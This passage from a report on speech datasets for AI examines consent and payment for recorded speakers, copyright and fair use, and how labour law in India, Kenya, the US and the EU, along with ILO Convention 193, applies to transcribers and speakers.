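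Defenders of web collection reply that rare languages will be left out if developers have to negotiate for every recording. The worry is reasonable, since speech recognition that doesn't support a language gives its speakers another reason to use English. But there was an alternative for Māori. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that Te Hiku, a broadcaster trusted by the community, had gathered about 310 hours of recorded sentences in ten days from roughly 2,500 people who had chosen to take part. The argument for web collection is stronger for a language with no such organisation, but a developer should look for one before assuming that none exists.

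Running Wolf, who works on speech recognition for Native American languages, said in RNZ's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that companies have no legal obligation to compensate communities for their data. As a result, he said, many communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations. Taking recordings without asking may therefore make communities less willing to work with later developers, including those who would have paid.

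### African data and open research

African researchers have made a related criticism of open data. In *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (2021), Rediet Abebe, Kehinde Aruleba, Abeba Birhane and colleagues argue that people outside the continent too often lead discussions about sharing African data, even when the data was extracted from African communities. When sharing goes badly, outsiders tend to blame a lack of skills or infrastructure, which the researchers argue hides unequal power, including over who sets the terms and who gains.

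This applies to volunteered speech as well as scraped speech. The East African communities that asked for a stricter licence had recruited their own contributors, who had agreed to take part. But the communities saw that a foreign company could build a profitable product from the recordings and owe them nothing. Krewer reports that many contributors knew such products could be lucrative, and that people in Kenya often asked organisers, "Where are our voices going?"

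The usual argument for open datasets is that they let anyone check research results and build tools for languages that companies neglect. African researchers need open data too, often more than well-funded laboratories do. A restrictive licence can exclude a Ugandan student as well as a multinational, and a small group that issues one may be unable to enforce it against the multinational. The argument is convincing where the data is open and local people can use it, but it doesn't justify a company copying speech from the web and keeping the dataset to itself.

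### Consent, licences and copyright

In *Beyond Extraction*, a talk published by the Open Source Initiative, the Mozilla Data Collective describes the speech behind models such as Whisper as "likely gathered without the consent of the speakers". Mozilla has an interest in making this claim, since it offers an alternative to scraping. But the claim is hard to dispute, because nobody could have contacted every speaker in the 680,000 hours of miscellaneous web audio used to train Whisper.

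A dataset's licence is poor evidence of permission. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre et al., 2024) traced datasets back to their original sources and found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80 percent of the source content in widely used ones carried non-commercial restrictions. The restrictions were lost as teams built on one another's work. The audit covered the terms attached to content, not whether speakers had consented. An uploader may choose a Creative Commons licence for an interview without having asked the guest about AI training or any other use of the recording.

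Developers often argue that they don't need a licence. In the United States they rely on *fair use*, which permits some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The ruling concerned text and doesn't determine how courts will treat podcasts, but it suggests that how a developer obtained its copies may matter as much as how it used them.

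The European Union's 2019 copyright directive makes exceptions for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works to mine them for scientific research if they have lawful access. Anyone else with lawful access, including a company, may also copy works for mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. A podcaster who wants to keep her archive out of commercial training therefore has to opt out, and for online material she has to do so in a form that software can read.

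These rules do little to settle what a developer owes a speaker. The copyright in a podcast usually belongs to whoever produced it, and US courts have held that a voice itself cannot be copyrighted. If a developer bought a licence, the whole fee might go to a production company and none to the guest. Where a copyright exception applies, the developer must still comply with other laws. The EU directive expressly leaves data protection law in force, so a developer that copies identifiable voices still needs a lawful basis for using them.

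### Paid transcribers, unpaid speakers

Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriSwitch*, treat speakers and annotators very differently. The researchers, from Intron Health, collected 61.36 hours of speech in which people switch between languages, often within a sentence. The collection covers 16 African languages and varieties and is for testing systems, not training them. Bilingual annotators chose the audio from YouTube videos and podcasts "under permissive licenses". Native speakers then transcribed it for $10 to $50 an hour, which the paper describes as above local market rates.

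The paper describes no attempt to ask or pay the people in the recordings. Its ethics section covers the transcribers' pay, flexible hours and protection from harmful content. The original speakers are mentioned only under data provenance, where the researchers explain that they removed source links to prevent anyone from tracing clips directly to their creators.

Speech of this kind is useful because scripted dialogue and artificially mixed sentences don't capture how bilingual people talk. The tests also exposed a real failing. Even the best system got 36 percent of words wrong on average, and no system had an error rate below 24 percent in any language. Speakers of these languages gain from this knowledge, but so does Intron. The recordings helped it show that its own product, Sahara V2.5, had a lower error rate than its competitors' systems in nine of the twelve languages tested.

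A budget large enough for decent transcription could probably also have covered a modest fee for the speakers. If each hour of audio took six hours to transcribe, transcription at the paper's rates would have cost about $3,700 to $18,400, before review. Paying speakers the same hourly rates for the time they can be heard would have added $614 to $3,068, a sixth as much. The right price may differ, since a licence fee would suit podcasters better than a wage.

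Contacting the speakers would have taken more effort, though perhaps less than for a dataset of a million hours. Annotators selected the audio themselves, so they presumably knew which channel or podcast it came from and could have noted how to reach its owner. Guests would have been harder to find, but the team could have begun by asking hosts for permission and for help contacting the other people on the recording.

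Removing the links gives the speakers some privacy, since a casual user can't click through to a name. The protection is weak, because anyone can search the web for a distinctive sentence from a transcript, and software can compare voices. Without the links, speakers also may not know that they are in the dataset, in which case they can't ask the researchers to remove them, and a sponsor who later wanted to pay them wouldn't know whom to pay. The Creative Commons licence that YouTube offers requires users to credit the creator, so if the videos carried that licence, a release without credits would seem to conflict with its terms.

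It would be better to keep the source of each clip in a private file. The team could then answer removal requests, pass on any money and publish a general list of creators who want credit, without attaching a name to every clip.

### Settlements and lawsuits

Some people have received money for recordings after they were made, mostly through the voice-assistant settlements described earlier. Neither Apple nor Google admitted wrongdoing in those settlements.

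Apple's $95 million settlement over Siri offered claimants up to $20 per eligible device for up to five devices, or $100 at most. Claimants had to declare under oath that Siri had switched on unprompted during a private conversation. Like Google's $68 million settlement, Apple's tied payments mainly to devices rather than to the amount of speech recorded.

Neither settlement therefore sets a market price for speech, and people who never filed a claim get nothing. Sometimes none of the money goes to the people who were recorded. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay the US government a $25 million civil penalty after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings for too long.

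More recent lawsuits directly target AI development. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reported in August on suits alleging that nine companies harvested users' recordings without consent to train AI models. Google and Meta have asked federal judges to dismiss claims by book narrators and others who allege that the companies used their voices to develop AI, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). David Greene, a former host at the US broadcaster NPR, is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, a research tool that can generate podcast-style conversations. Coats's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026) reports that in October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, which argued that the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true.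 The case can continue, but the judge hasn't decided whether Greene's allegations are correct.

Well-known broadcasters and narrators have an advantage in such cases, because other people recognise their voices and they can point to hours of published work. An ordinary podcast guest would first have to discover that her speech was in a dataset. If the developer keeps its training data secret or removes the links to its sources, she may never learn that she has a claim.

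## Finding out which national labour rules apply

When a project recruits and pays people itself, labour law may set their minimum pay. Whether it does depends on the facts about each person, and checking those facts in a fixed order helps.

The labour rules that apply usually depend on where the person works. A transcriber in Nairobi normally has the protection of Kenyan law, even if the company is in San Francisco and the contract names California law. Under the European Union's Rome I Regulation, a choice of law in an employment contract can't take away the mandatory protections of the country where the employee usually works. A company recording speakers in nine countries may have to look up nine sets of rules.

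The next step is to find out who directs the work. A data vendor may sign the contract while its client writes the instructions, supplies the software and decides what counts as an error. Whoever can change the task, reject the work or cut off a worker's access is a likely employer, and there may be more than one.

These facts determine employment status. Courts give little weight to a clause that calls someone an independent contractor if the person worked on an employer's terms. German and French law have this principle, and the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) also treats actual practice as more relevant than what a contract theoretically allows.

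The last step is to look up the pay rules for that status. An employee is usually entitled to a minimum wage, while a self-employed person gets the price she agreed to. Some countries also have a status in between. In Britain, for example, people with "worker" status are entitled to the minimum wage but can't claim unfair dismissal.

Employers can generally pay employees a piece rate, as long as it adds up to at least the minimum wage for the hours worked. The earlier invented example paid $4.50 per hour of work, which is below the US federal minimum of $7.25. An employer would have to pay an American employee working at that pace at least $24.17 per validated hour, instead of $15.

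### Three people on one project

Suppose a company and a university build a dataset together. A speaker reads 300 sentences in 100 minutes and never returns. A transcriber logs in for 20 hours a week for a year, follows a long style guide and loses access if her accuracy score drops. A third person records an hour of conversation for a linguist studying how a dialect's vowels have changed.

The transcriber looks most like an employee, because the company controls how she works and she relies on it for a regular income. The speaker also works to a specification, but her work for the company ends the same afternoon. She is therefore less likely to be an employee, although someone can be employed for a single day. The third person is a research subject. The linguist wants to learn about her speech rather than buy a product from her.

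The project may call all three "contributors", but that word has no legal effect. Their legal status can also change without a new contract. For example, if the speaker returns every week and starts validating other people's clips, her position becomes much more like the transcriber's.

### Control, dependence and the ABC test

Many countries decide whether someone is an employee by looking at control, which French lawyers call *subordination*. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, describes subordination in *Chambre criminelle, 5 avril 2022, 20-81.775* (2022) as work under an employer who can give orders, check that the worker follows them and punish failures. German law similarly defines an employee as someone who is personally dependent and mostly can't organise her own work and hours.

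Any customer gives some instructions, so courts distinguish between directing the result and directing the process. A client can ask a freelance transcriber for transcripts of 1,000 minutes of audio in a certain format by Friday. The arrangement looks more like employment if the client uses software to assign her one clip at a time, limit the minutes she may spend on it and prescribe each step.

US federal law tests for economic dependence, meaning whether a person is in business for herself or depends on someone else's business for work. A voice actor who owns a studio, negotiates fees and has several clients is in business for herself. A transcriber who accepts a fixed rate and can earn more only by working longer probably isn't. An earlier fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Labor describes this test as broader than the control standard in many other federal laws. German courts don't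 regard economic dependence alone as enough to make someone an employee, so the same transcriber could be an employee in the United States but self-employed in Germany.

California's ABC test begins by presuming that the worker is an employee. The company has to prove all three of these conditions to rebut the presumption:

- A: it does not control or direct how she does the work, either in the contract or in practice.
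- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: she has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Condition B is hard for a data company to meet, because labelling or recording data is its business. A hospital that commissions a few recordings to test its phone system would meet it more easily. A professional voice actor may satisfy condition C, but someone who has never recorded anything won't.

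The ABC test also has no minimum number of hours. Read literally, it could make a person who records for one afternoon an employee of a speech data company, although it isn't clear that a court would apply it that way. California exempts some occupations, including freelance translators who meet certain conditions, and courts classify those workers by an older test that weighs many factors.

### Two rulings on microtasks

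A German court and a French court reached opposite results in cases about people who used a phone app to do small tasks such as photographing shop displays. These tasks resemble recording or labelling clips.

The German worker did 2,978 jobs in eleven months for a platform that *The Platform Economy*, an article from the South African research unit SALDRU, identifies as Roamler. A lawyer affiliated with SALDRU represented him. He sued because the platform had told him by email that it would offer him no more jobs and would delete his account, not because of low pay. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's judgment, *Arbeitnehmerstatus eines Crowdworkers* (2020), he worked about 20 hours a week and earned an average of €1,749 a month. That is roughly €20 an hour before costs, or €17 if the figure included value-added tax, which the parties disputed. Germany's minimum wage in 2018 was €8.84.

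The framework contract left the worker free to refuse any job, and the platform didn't have to offer him one. Two lower courts in Munich had therefore ruled against him. The Federal Labour Court agreed that the contract was not an employment contract, but concluded from the way he actually worked that he was an employee.

He had to do the jobs himself. The contract nominally let him use subcontractors, but he could not transfer his account, and the platform treated sharing it as fraud. The jobs were simple, and the app prescribed the steps and usually gave him two hours to complete them. He could choose whether to take the photographs or ask the questions first, but the court considered this freedom minimal.

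The court gave particular weight to how the app influenced which jobs he took. He earned experience points for completed jobs, and a higher level let him hold more jobs at once. At level 15 he could accept fifteen and choose their order. Workers had to keep accepting jobs to make the work worthwhile, so the platform could plan almost as if it had its own staff.

The court recognised him as an employee, but BIICL's *Case No 9 AZR 102/20* reports that a precautionary notice the company gave in June 2019 validly ended the employment. The court sent his claim for €4,723 in pay back to a lower court.

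The French case concerned the company Clic and Walk. The published judgment doesn't name it, but CMS's *Les « Clicwalkers » ne sont pas des salariés* does. Clic and Walk's users, called clicwalkers, reported on their shopping habits, gave opinions and checked products in shops in return for gift points or small sums. Prosecutors accused the company and its chief executive of concealing employment, citing 28 users who had each earned more than €600 in 2015 or 2016. An appeal court in Douai convicted both in 2020 and fined the company €50,000 and the executive €5,000.

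The Cour de cassation overturned the convictions in April 2022. Clicwalkers could abandon a task midway, they received no instructions while doing it, and the company had no power to supervise or punish them during the work. The company did check the results and could refuse to pay for a task done wrongly, but the court held that this did not make it an employer.

Some of the facts that helped the French company were also present in the German case. The German worker could cancel a job after accepting it, and the platform said he did so 17 times. Both companies gave detailed written instructions and withheld pay for unsatisfactory work. But the courts differed over what counts as control. The German court found that precise instructions given in advance were enough to leave a person doing simple work with little freedom, while the French court looked for orders and supervision during the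 task.

The German worker also had a regular part-time income, while the people the French prosecution relied on might have earned €50 a month, and the French judgment describes nothing like the German system of levels. The French case was a criminal prosecution that none of the clicwalkers joined. The Cour de cassation's employment chamber had decided in 2020 that an Uber driver was an employee, so a French microtask worker with a steady income and a stricter app could still win employee status.

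By this reasoning, someone who reads sentences for one afternoon is close to the clicwalkers. A transcriber who has a personal account, follows prescribed steps and earns a score that unlocks more work is closer to the German worker, as is a speaker who records for months to qualify for better-paid batches. ILO Convention 193 and the EU Platform Work Directive deal specifically with platform work, but both rulings predate the convention and the deadline for applying the directive.

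### India

India brought four labour codes into force on 21 November 2025, replacing 29 older laws. The Code on Wages entitles employees in every occupation to a minimum wage, whereas the previous law covered only occupations on official lists. The Code on Social Security defines a *gig worker* as someone who earns from work "outside of traditional employer-employee relationship" and a *platform worker* as someone who does such work through an online platform.

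The Code on Wages gives the minimum wage only to employees, so people who are genuinely gig workers aren't entitled to it. They can register for social security schemes, partly funded by companies the law calls *aggregators*, which contribute 1 to 2 percent of their annual turnover, capped at 5 percent of what they pay gig and platform workers. These schemes may eventually help a speaker with insurance or a pension, but they don't set a minimum price for a recording.

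An aggregator is a digital intermediary that connects buyers of a service with sellers. A microtask marketplace fits this definition fairly well. A company that records speech for its own dataset is harder to classify because it is the buyer.

Calling someone a gig worker doesn't prevent a court from finding that she is an employee. In *Silver Jubilee Tailoring House* (1973), India's Supreme Court held that tailors on piece rates were employees of a shop even though they had no fixed hours. It gave weight to the shop's right to reject a garment and have the tailor sew it again. A validator who rejects a clip and asks for another has a similar power, and Indian courts may give that power more weight than the French court did. But the tailors generally worked in the shop on its sewing machines, so the comparison is weaker for someone who records at home on her own phone.

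India has no single minimum wage. States set rates by skill and sometimes by area, and the central government can set a floor for them. In Delhi, the April 2025 rates were ₹18,456 a month for unskilled work and ₹22,411 for skilled work, or about ₹89 and ₹108 an hour for 26 eight-hour days a month. Delhi normally adjusts its rates for inflation twice a year, so an employer has to find the latest notification. The employer also has to decide which skill level applies, and accurate transcription of a regional language is unlikely to count as unskilled.

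If the government hasn't set a minimum piece rate for a job, an employee paid by the piece must still earn at least the minimum time rate. A company that hires workers through a contractor may have to pay them itself if the contractor fails to.

### Kenya

Kenya's Employment Act of 2007 covers people who work for wages under a contract of service, which can be oral. It expressly provides for piece work, so paying per clip doesn't by itself exclude anyone from the Act.

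The Act also covers casual employees, whom an employer hires for no more than 24 hours at a time and pays at the end of each day. If someone works continuous days that add up to a month or more, the casual job becomes ordinary employment with notice rights. A project that hires validators by the day for six weeks can therefore unintentionally end up with employees who have notice rights.

Kenya's government sets minimum wages by order, according to occupation and location. The order that took effect in November 2024 set the minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi at KSh 16,113.75 a month, about $125, before housing allowance. It also sets separate rates for people hired by the day or the hour, and lower rates for smaller towns. It doesn't list data annotation, so an employer has to choose the closest listed occupation. The government often announces increases on 1 May, so a payer should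 check for a later order before relying on the 2024 figures.

Outsourcing companies such as Sama have hired data labellers on employment contracts, and the minimum wage clearly applies to these workers. Other labellers have worked through microtask sites such as Remotasks, which treated them as independent contractors. Their legal status is still unsettled in Kenya, and a court would have to look at how the site controlled their work.

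The best-known Kenyan cases concern content moderators who reviewed Facebook posts for Meta while working for contractors. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over pay and working conditions. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, but in February 2023 a judge refused to remove it from the case. In a second case, brought by about 185 moderators, a judge provisionally found in June 2023 that Meta was their real employer, partly because it provided the digital workspace. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could proceed.

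A foreign company that commissions transcription through a Nairobi vendor should take these rulings seriously, particularly if it supplies the software and sets the accuracy targets. The rulings are less useful to a freelance transcriber, because the moderators already had employment contracts with another company and the dispute was over whether Meta was also responsible. A freelancer would first have to prove that she was an employee.

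### The United States

The Fair Labor Standards Act sets the US federal minimum wage, which has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Reed Smith's *DOL proposes new rule on independent contractor classification* (2026) points out that the Act neither covers nor defines independent contractors. Courts and the Department of Labor developed the test of economic dependence to supply the missing definition.

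On November 19, 2026, the department announced a rule changing its version of the test, effective January 22, 2027. The new rule gives priority to how much control the worker and the company each have over the work, and to whether the worker can make a profit or loss through her own initiative or investment. Skill, the permanence of the relationship and whether the work is part of an integrated production process also count. The rule replaces one from 2024 that weighed six factors without ranking them.

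The new rule could support classifying annotators as either contractors or employees. Choosing their own hours suggests that they are contractors. Software that assigns tasks and limits the time for each suggests that they are employees, as does being able to earn more only by working longer. The department's 14 worked examples include digital platform workers, and a US project should compare its arrangements with those examples.

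The 2024 rule formally remains in place until January, but the department has already stopped enforcing it. *DOL’s Guidance on How to Determine Employee or Independent Contractor Status* (2025), a notice from the subcontractors' trade association ASA, reports that federal investigators received instructions in May 2025 not to apply the rule's analysis. In private lawsuits, judges may interpret the Act differently from the department, because since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

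State law can be stricter, and the federal rule does not override it. California uses the ABC test to decide who is an employee, and its minimum wage in 2026 is $16.90 an hour. At the pace assumed above, a speaker who counted as an employee there would need about $56 per validated hour to earn that minimum. California also requires employers to pay piece-rate employees separately for rest breaks and other unproductive time.

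Several workers have sued AI data companies for misclassifying employees as contractors. In December 2024 Steve McKinney sued Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, in San Francisco. He alleged that its software regularly captured workers' screens and that Scale reduced their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by a law firm that represents workers, reports that Scale agreed to a $12.5 million settlement while denying liability, and that the court gave preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026, so someone who did the same tasks while living in Nairobi would receive nothing from it.

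Surge AI, a competitor, faces similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports the allegation that Surge gained a "major windfall in labor costs" by calling annotators contractors. *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the case, lists unpaid training time among the complaints against both companies. A third company, Mercor, is a defendant in a Texas federal case filed in May 2026. Morse's *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026) reports that Mercor asked the judge to send that dispute to arbitration, a private process outside the courts.

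These lawsuits give companies a financial reason to reconsider how they classify annotators, but they provide little legal guidance so far. The Scale settlement left the workers' status undecided, and a private arbitrator's decision in the Mercor case would not bind courts in later cases. The lawsuits also concern people who did repeated annotation work, so they offer even less guidance on a speaker who records once.

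### Paying research participants

Universities often recruit speakers as research participants and describe what they pay as compensation or a thank-you. An ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board, usually has to approve the study first. In *What's the Price of a Research Subject?* (1999), Neal Dickert and Christine Grady describe three ways to set such payments. A researcher can offer whatever attracts enough people, pay a standard wage for unskilled work, or only refund expenses.

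Ethics committees mostly worry about participants being paid too much. In its guidance on clinical trials, the US Food and Drug Administration treats payment as a recruitment incentive, not as a benefit that can justify risk, and advises researchers to pay participants as a study progresses instead of making all payment depend on finishing. India's national guidelines for health research allow payment for expenses, time and inconvenience but warn against undue inducement. In Kenya, a researcher generally needs both ethical approval and a research licence.

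None of these procedures sets a minimum wage. A committee can approve a $5 voucher for two hours of recording because the voucher doesn't pressure people to take part, without considering whether the speaker is legally an employee. The committee's approval is therefore not a defence to a wage claim.

The case for treating someone as a participant is strongest when the research is about that person. US federal research rules define research as an investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge, and a human subject partly as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. The vowel study and the person in it fit these definitions. Researchers don't normally treat such people as employees, although the Fair Labor Standards Act doesn't expressly exempt them and US courts have seldom considered whether it covers them.

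Calling a transcriber a "participant" in her contract doesn't make her one. She turns other people's speech into text that the project needs whether or not anyone studies her. If a researcher also studies why transcribers disagree, she can be both a research subject and an employee, and she would then need both the study's ethical protections and her wage.

Speakers are harder to classify as workers or research participants when a university records thousands of them for a dataset that a company will sell. The project may produce research, but the speakers are also making a commercial product. Quotas, rejected clips and orders to re-record make the arrangement look like work. Piece rates are also hard to reconcile with the usual promise that participants can stop at any time without penalty, especially if a speaker who leaves before the last sentence loses all her pay.

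A speaker's willingness to go unpaid may not settle the matter either. In *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), people who worked in a religious organisation's businesses insisted that they were volunteers. The US Supreme Court held that they were employees because they worked in expectation of food, clothing and shelter. By analogy, paying speakers in gift cards instead of wages won't necessarily keep a commercial recording project outside the Act.

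A project that is still unsure can pay everyone at least the local minimum wage for all the time involved. For 100 minutes, that is $12.08 at the US federal rate and $28.17 at California's. This greatly reduces the risk of a claim for unpaid wages, but the project may still have other duties, such as payroll taxes and accident insurance, if the speaker is an employee.

### Status in the three countries

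| Person | India | Kenya | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speaker | Settled: no minimum wage for a genuine gig worker. Uncertain: whether control over her recordings could make her an employee. | Settled: casual employees have a minimum wage. Uncertain: whether one paid recording session counts as casual employment. | Settled: no federal minimum for a genuine contractor. Uncertain: whether California's ABC test covers a single session. |
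| Regular transcriber | Settled: minimum wage if she is an employee, even on a piece rate. Uncertain: her status if she works through an app. | Settled: minimum wage for an outsourcing company's employees. Uncertain: the status of freelancers and the liability of foreign clients. | Settled: minimum wage if she is an employee. Uncertain: the federal status of annotators on contractor terms. In California, data companies have difficulty meeting condition B. |
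| Research participant | Settled: health research needs ethical review of payments. Uncertain: the status of speakers when a company will sell the dataset. | Settled: ethical approval doesn't replace labour law. Uncertain: the status of speakers in commercial datasets. | Settled: the label "participant" doesn't decide status. Uncertain: whether wage law covers paid subjects who help make a product. |

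## What the 2026 platform-work rules change

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour standards agency, adopted Convention 193, the first treaty on work through digital platforms. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its protections into national law. Both cover online work such as transcription, as well as taxi rides and food delivery. Neither sets a rate of pay. Few data workers can rely on either yet, because the Convention is not in force and most EU countries missed the deadline. Projects that will run for several years should still plan for both.

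### Who counts as a platform and a worker

Article 1 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a *digital labour platform* as an organisation, or in some countries an individual, that uses digital technology and automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request. A *digital platform worker* is anyone who does such work for pay, regardless of employment status. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling as one kind of online work covered.

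A website that only publishes job advertisements for transcribers is probably not a platform. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) argues that the negotiating record supports excluding job boards that play no part in matching, payment or ratings. De Stefano is a labour law professor who assisted the workers' delegates during the negotiations.

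Unpaid speakers also fall outside the definition. Article 1 does not count compensation for expenses as remuneration, so a Common Voice volunteer who receives only a mobile data bundle is probably not a platform worker. Article 2 lets a country exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they raise substantial special problems. The government must first consult employers' and workers' organisations and must give the ILO its reasons.

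### The split in Article 10

Article 9 requires governments to ensure that platform workers have the correct employment status, judged mainly by how they do the work and how they earn their pay. It does not make anyone an employee. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026), a record kept by the EU's agency for research on working conditions, confirms that the Convention neither prescribes a status nor prohibits self-employment. National status tests still decide who is an employee, and Article 10 then gives employees much more than it gives the self-employed:

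- Every platform worker must receive the pay she is due on time and in full, minus lawful deductions.
- Employees must also receive at least the minimum wage, if one applies to them, and compensation for expenses in line with national law and practice.
- For the self-employed, governments must "give consideration" to extending the wage floor. A government that considers this and decides against it has complied.

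In this invented example, a platform pays $12 for transcribing an hour of audio. The transcriber types for six hours, spends another hour logged in waiting for clips, and uses $1 of mobile data. The local minimum wage is $3 an hour, and employers have to refund expenses.

| Employment status | Platform owes | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | $12 | $1.57 |
| Employee, waiting time not counted | $19 | $2.57 |
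| Employee, waiting time counted | $22 | $3.00 |

The Convention doesn't mention waiting time. Subasinghe, legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, argues that older ILO conventions already cover it, because they count the time a worker is at her employer's disposal as working time. He puts the time workers spend logged in without pay at up to 40 percent of working time on platforms. His argument is strong for a transcriber who loses a clip unless she accepts it within seconds, but weaker for someone who can leave the page open and do something else.

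The split matters because many crowd-work platforms treat annotators as self-employed, and a speaker who records once is unlikely to be an employee. Article 10 protects the price these people agreed to, however low. Article 1 defines pay as the amount due under the law, a collective agreement or a contract. If a valid contract offers nothing for rejected clips, Article 10 doesn't create a right to payment for them.

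Some summaries of the Convention misstate its pay provisions. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, lists the minimum wage among protections that apply regardless of employment status, which contradicts Article 10. The ILO's press release, *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026), describes the Convention as encouraging states to extend adequate pay to all workers, but the Convention only requires states to consider doing so. Article numbers also vary. Subasinghe cites Article 16 for the review of automated decisions, which is Article 15 in the adopted text.

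### Explanations, reviews and recordings

Platforms will have to give all workers, including the self-employed, accurate and understandable information about their pay and any deductions (Article 11). A speaker, for example, could receive a statement showing how many of her clips the project accepted and rejected, and the pay rate. Before she starts, the platform will also have to tell her about any automated systems that monitor or evaluate her work (Article 13).

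Under Article 15, a worker can ask for a written explanation when software makes a significant decision that harms her working arrangements and access to work. She can also ask for a review if the decision withholds money due to her or closes her account. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement", which De Stefano takes to mean that a person must be able to reverse the decision.

Speech projects often mix automated and human checks. If a noise detector rejects 200 of a speaker's clips and she loses the money, she has a reasonable case for a review, although the platform may reply that it owed nothing for clips it never accepted. Article 15 probably doesn't apply if a human validator rejects the same clips, even though she loses just as much. If software closes her account once validators have rejected a certain share of her work, the closure is an automated decision, and a useful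 review would also have to look at the validators' judgments.

Article 16 limits what platforms may do with workers' personal data and lets workers request access, correction and erasure, subject to record-keeping laws. For annotators, this data is mostly ratings and activity logs. Speakers' recordings are also personal data, so a speaker could plausibly ask a platform to erase them. But the article covers data that platforms process and doesn't expressly extend to a developer that has already bought a copy.

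### Contracts and vendors across borders

Article 19 provides that the law of the country where someone works should "preferably" govern their terms of work, unless other national or international rules provide otherwise. Governments must also take "contractual arrangements" into account. De Stefano argues that a platform cannot decide which law applies simply by naming a convenient country's law in its standard terms. This matters most for self-employed workers, because rules that protect employees from such clauses may not cover them. However, platforms' lawyers will point out that "preferably" is weak wording.

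Article 24 requires each country to apply the Convention to platforms that operate in its territory and people who work there. Where a country permits intermediaries, it must decide how to divide responsibility between them and the platforms. If an American annotation platform finds transcribers through a Nairobi vendor, the vendor is an intermediary. If Kenya had ratified the Convention, its government would have to decide what each company is responsible for.

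If the developer that ordered the transcripts is neither a platform nor an intermediary, the Convention doesn't make it responsible for the transcribers' pay. A national court might still find that it is their employer, as a Kenyan judge provisionally did in a case against Meta.

### The vote and ratification

Government, employer and worker delegates at the ILO's conference adopted the Convention by 406 votes to 8. Human Rights Watch, De Stefano, and EPLO (2026), an international organisation whose ambassador attended, all report 36 abstentions. *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, reports 38, probably by mistake.

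The United States and New Zealand voted against the rules, while India and Britain abstained, according to Le Poidevin of Reuters. The US delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, argued that overly rigid rules would hinder innovation and harm the workers they were meant to help. Countries that abstained or voted against can still ratify, but data workers in India and the United States can't count on ratification soon.

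The Convention takes effect twelve months after two countries register their ratifications, and it binds only countries that ratify. It therefore can't be in force anywhere before June 2027. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026. In September, trade unions in Mauritius, including an affiliate of BWI, a global federation of building workers' unions, were pressing the labour minister to ratify, according to BWI's news item *Mauritius*.

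Ratification wouldn't guarantee that anyone's pay changes. The ILO cannot force a government to comply, though members can file complaints that lead to investigations. Workers might be able to sue a platform once their country puts the Convention into national law. The conference ran out of time to finish a planned *recommendation*, a non-binding guide to applying the Convention.

### The EU's presumption of employment

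On employment status, the EU directive goes further than the Convention. If the facts show that a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is its employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Unlike a worker under California's ABC test, a European transcriber first has to present facts that indicate direction and control, such as instructions, time limits and an accuracy score that determines her access to work.

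The company can then try to rebut the presumption with evidence that she runs her own business. It might show that she negotiates her prices, decides how to do the work, can send a substitute and has other clients.

National law still largely determines what counts as direction and control. German and French courts disagreed in the microtask cases, and the directive doesn't settle that disagreement, so the same app could trigger the presumption in Germany but not in France. For contracts that began before 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date, so workers can't use it to claim back pay for earlier work.

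The directive's rules on automated management also protect self-employed workers. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate their performance, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. Workers can also contest significant decisions and have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It can protect a transcriber in Vilnius who works for a Californian company, but not one in Nairobi who works for a French company.

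Only four countries met the deadline, EUobserver reported (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Haász (2026), summarising EUobserver's count for the Hungarian outlet 444, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli had listed all but Lithuania on 1 December, so Lithuania's inclusion depends on EUobserver's reporting. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, while Germany and Denmark had not published a draft law.

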